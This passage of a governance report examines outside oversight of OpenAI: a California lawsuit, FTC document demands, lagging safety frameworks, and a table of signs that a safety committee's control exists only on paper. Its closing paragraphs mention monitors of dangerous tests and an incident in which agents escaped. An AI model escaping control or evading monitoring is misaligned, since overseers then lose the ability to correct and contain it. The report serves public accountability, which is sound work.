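Pusateri's account of cooperation contradicts Bonta's. The subpoenas and OpenAI's full replies would settle the disagreement, but they are not public.

The lawsuit is at an early stage, and the latest known step in court is the filing of the complaint. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI had put "growth and speed ahead of safety".

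### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The FTC has also begun collecting evidence. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, which cites CBS News, the FTC served civil investigative demands on OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. These resemble subpoenas, and the FTC can go to court if a company refuses to comply. It asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies as part of the investigation it had confirmed two weeks earlier.

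Consumer protection cases can change how a company is governed, because the FTC often settles them with orders that last for years. Its 2019 settlement with Facebook required an independent privacy committee on the company's board and regular outside assessments. A similar order for a frontier developer could set rules for a safety committee without changing anyone's voting power. A company has to accept such terms only if it settles or loses in court. A demand for documents is not a finding that the company broke the law.

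### Signs that a control exists only on paper

OpenAI's first year suggests several things to look for at any developer, and outsiders can see some of them much better than others.

| Warning sign | What an official could request | What the public can see at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers never change management's plans | Minutes and earlier drafts of decisions | Two requested delays, without dates or reasons |
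| Overseers hear about problems late | The date of each incident report to the committee | Almost nothing |
| Overseers depend on the people they oversee | Budgets, staff lists and contracts with outside lawyers | Announcements of new hires |
| The same people sit on both sides | Records of who stayed out of each decision | The members of both boards |
| Written rules fall behind practice | Internal reviews and exceptions to the rules | Published policies and their dates |

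OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, shows how written rules can become outdated. OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year, but the version in force in September 2026 dated from April 2025. It did not mention OpenAI's new corporate structure or the committee's power to require safeguards. OpenAI may have reviewed the document and decided that it needed no changes, but that became less convincing over the summer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability. Not For Private Gain notes that the framework still did not specify safeguards for models at that level, although OpenAI had said it would update the document before any model reached it. OpenAI did pause some of Astra's training and tests while it added protections.

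In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than the Preparedness Framework. For example, OpenAI says in the new document only that it "may" seek outside input, and the document mostly covers models released to the public, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models used internally. SB 53's penalties for breaking a framework apply to the newer document. An official comparing the two would want to know which one staff follow when the documents conflict.

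On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. These evaluators could find out whether monitors run during dangerous tests, which nobody outside OpenAI knew before July. Their announced task does not include checking how the Foundation supervises OpenAI Group.

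Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot yet verify most of what his own committee does. OpenAI could change this without revealing how its models work by publishing the contract that gives the committee its approval right, the dates of the two delays, and the date the committee first heard that agents had escaped.
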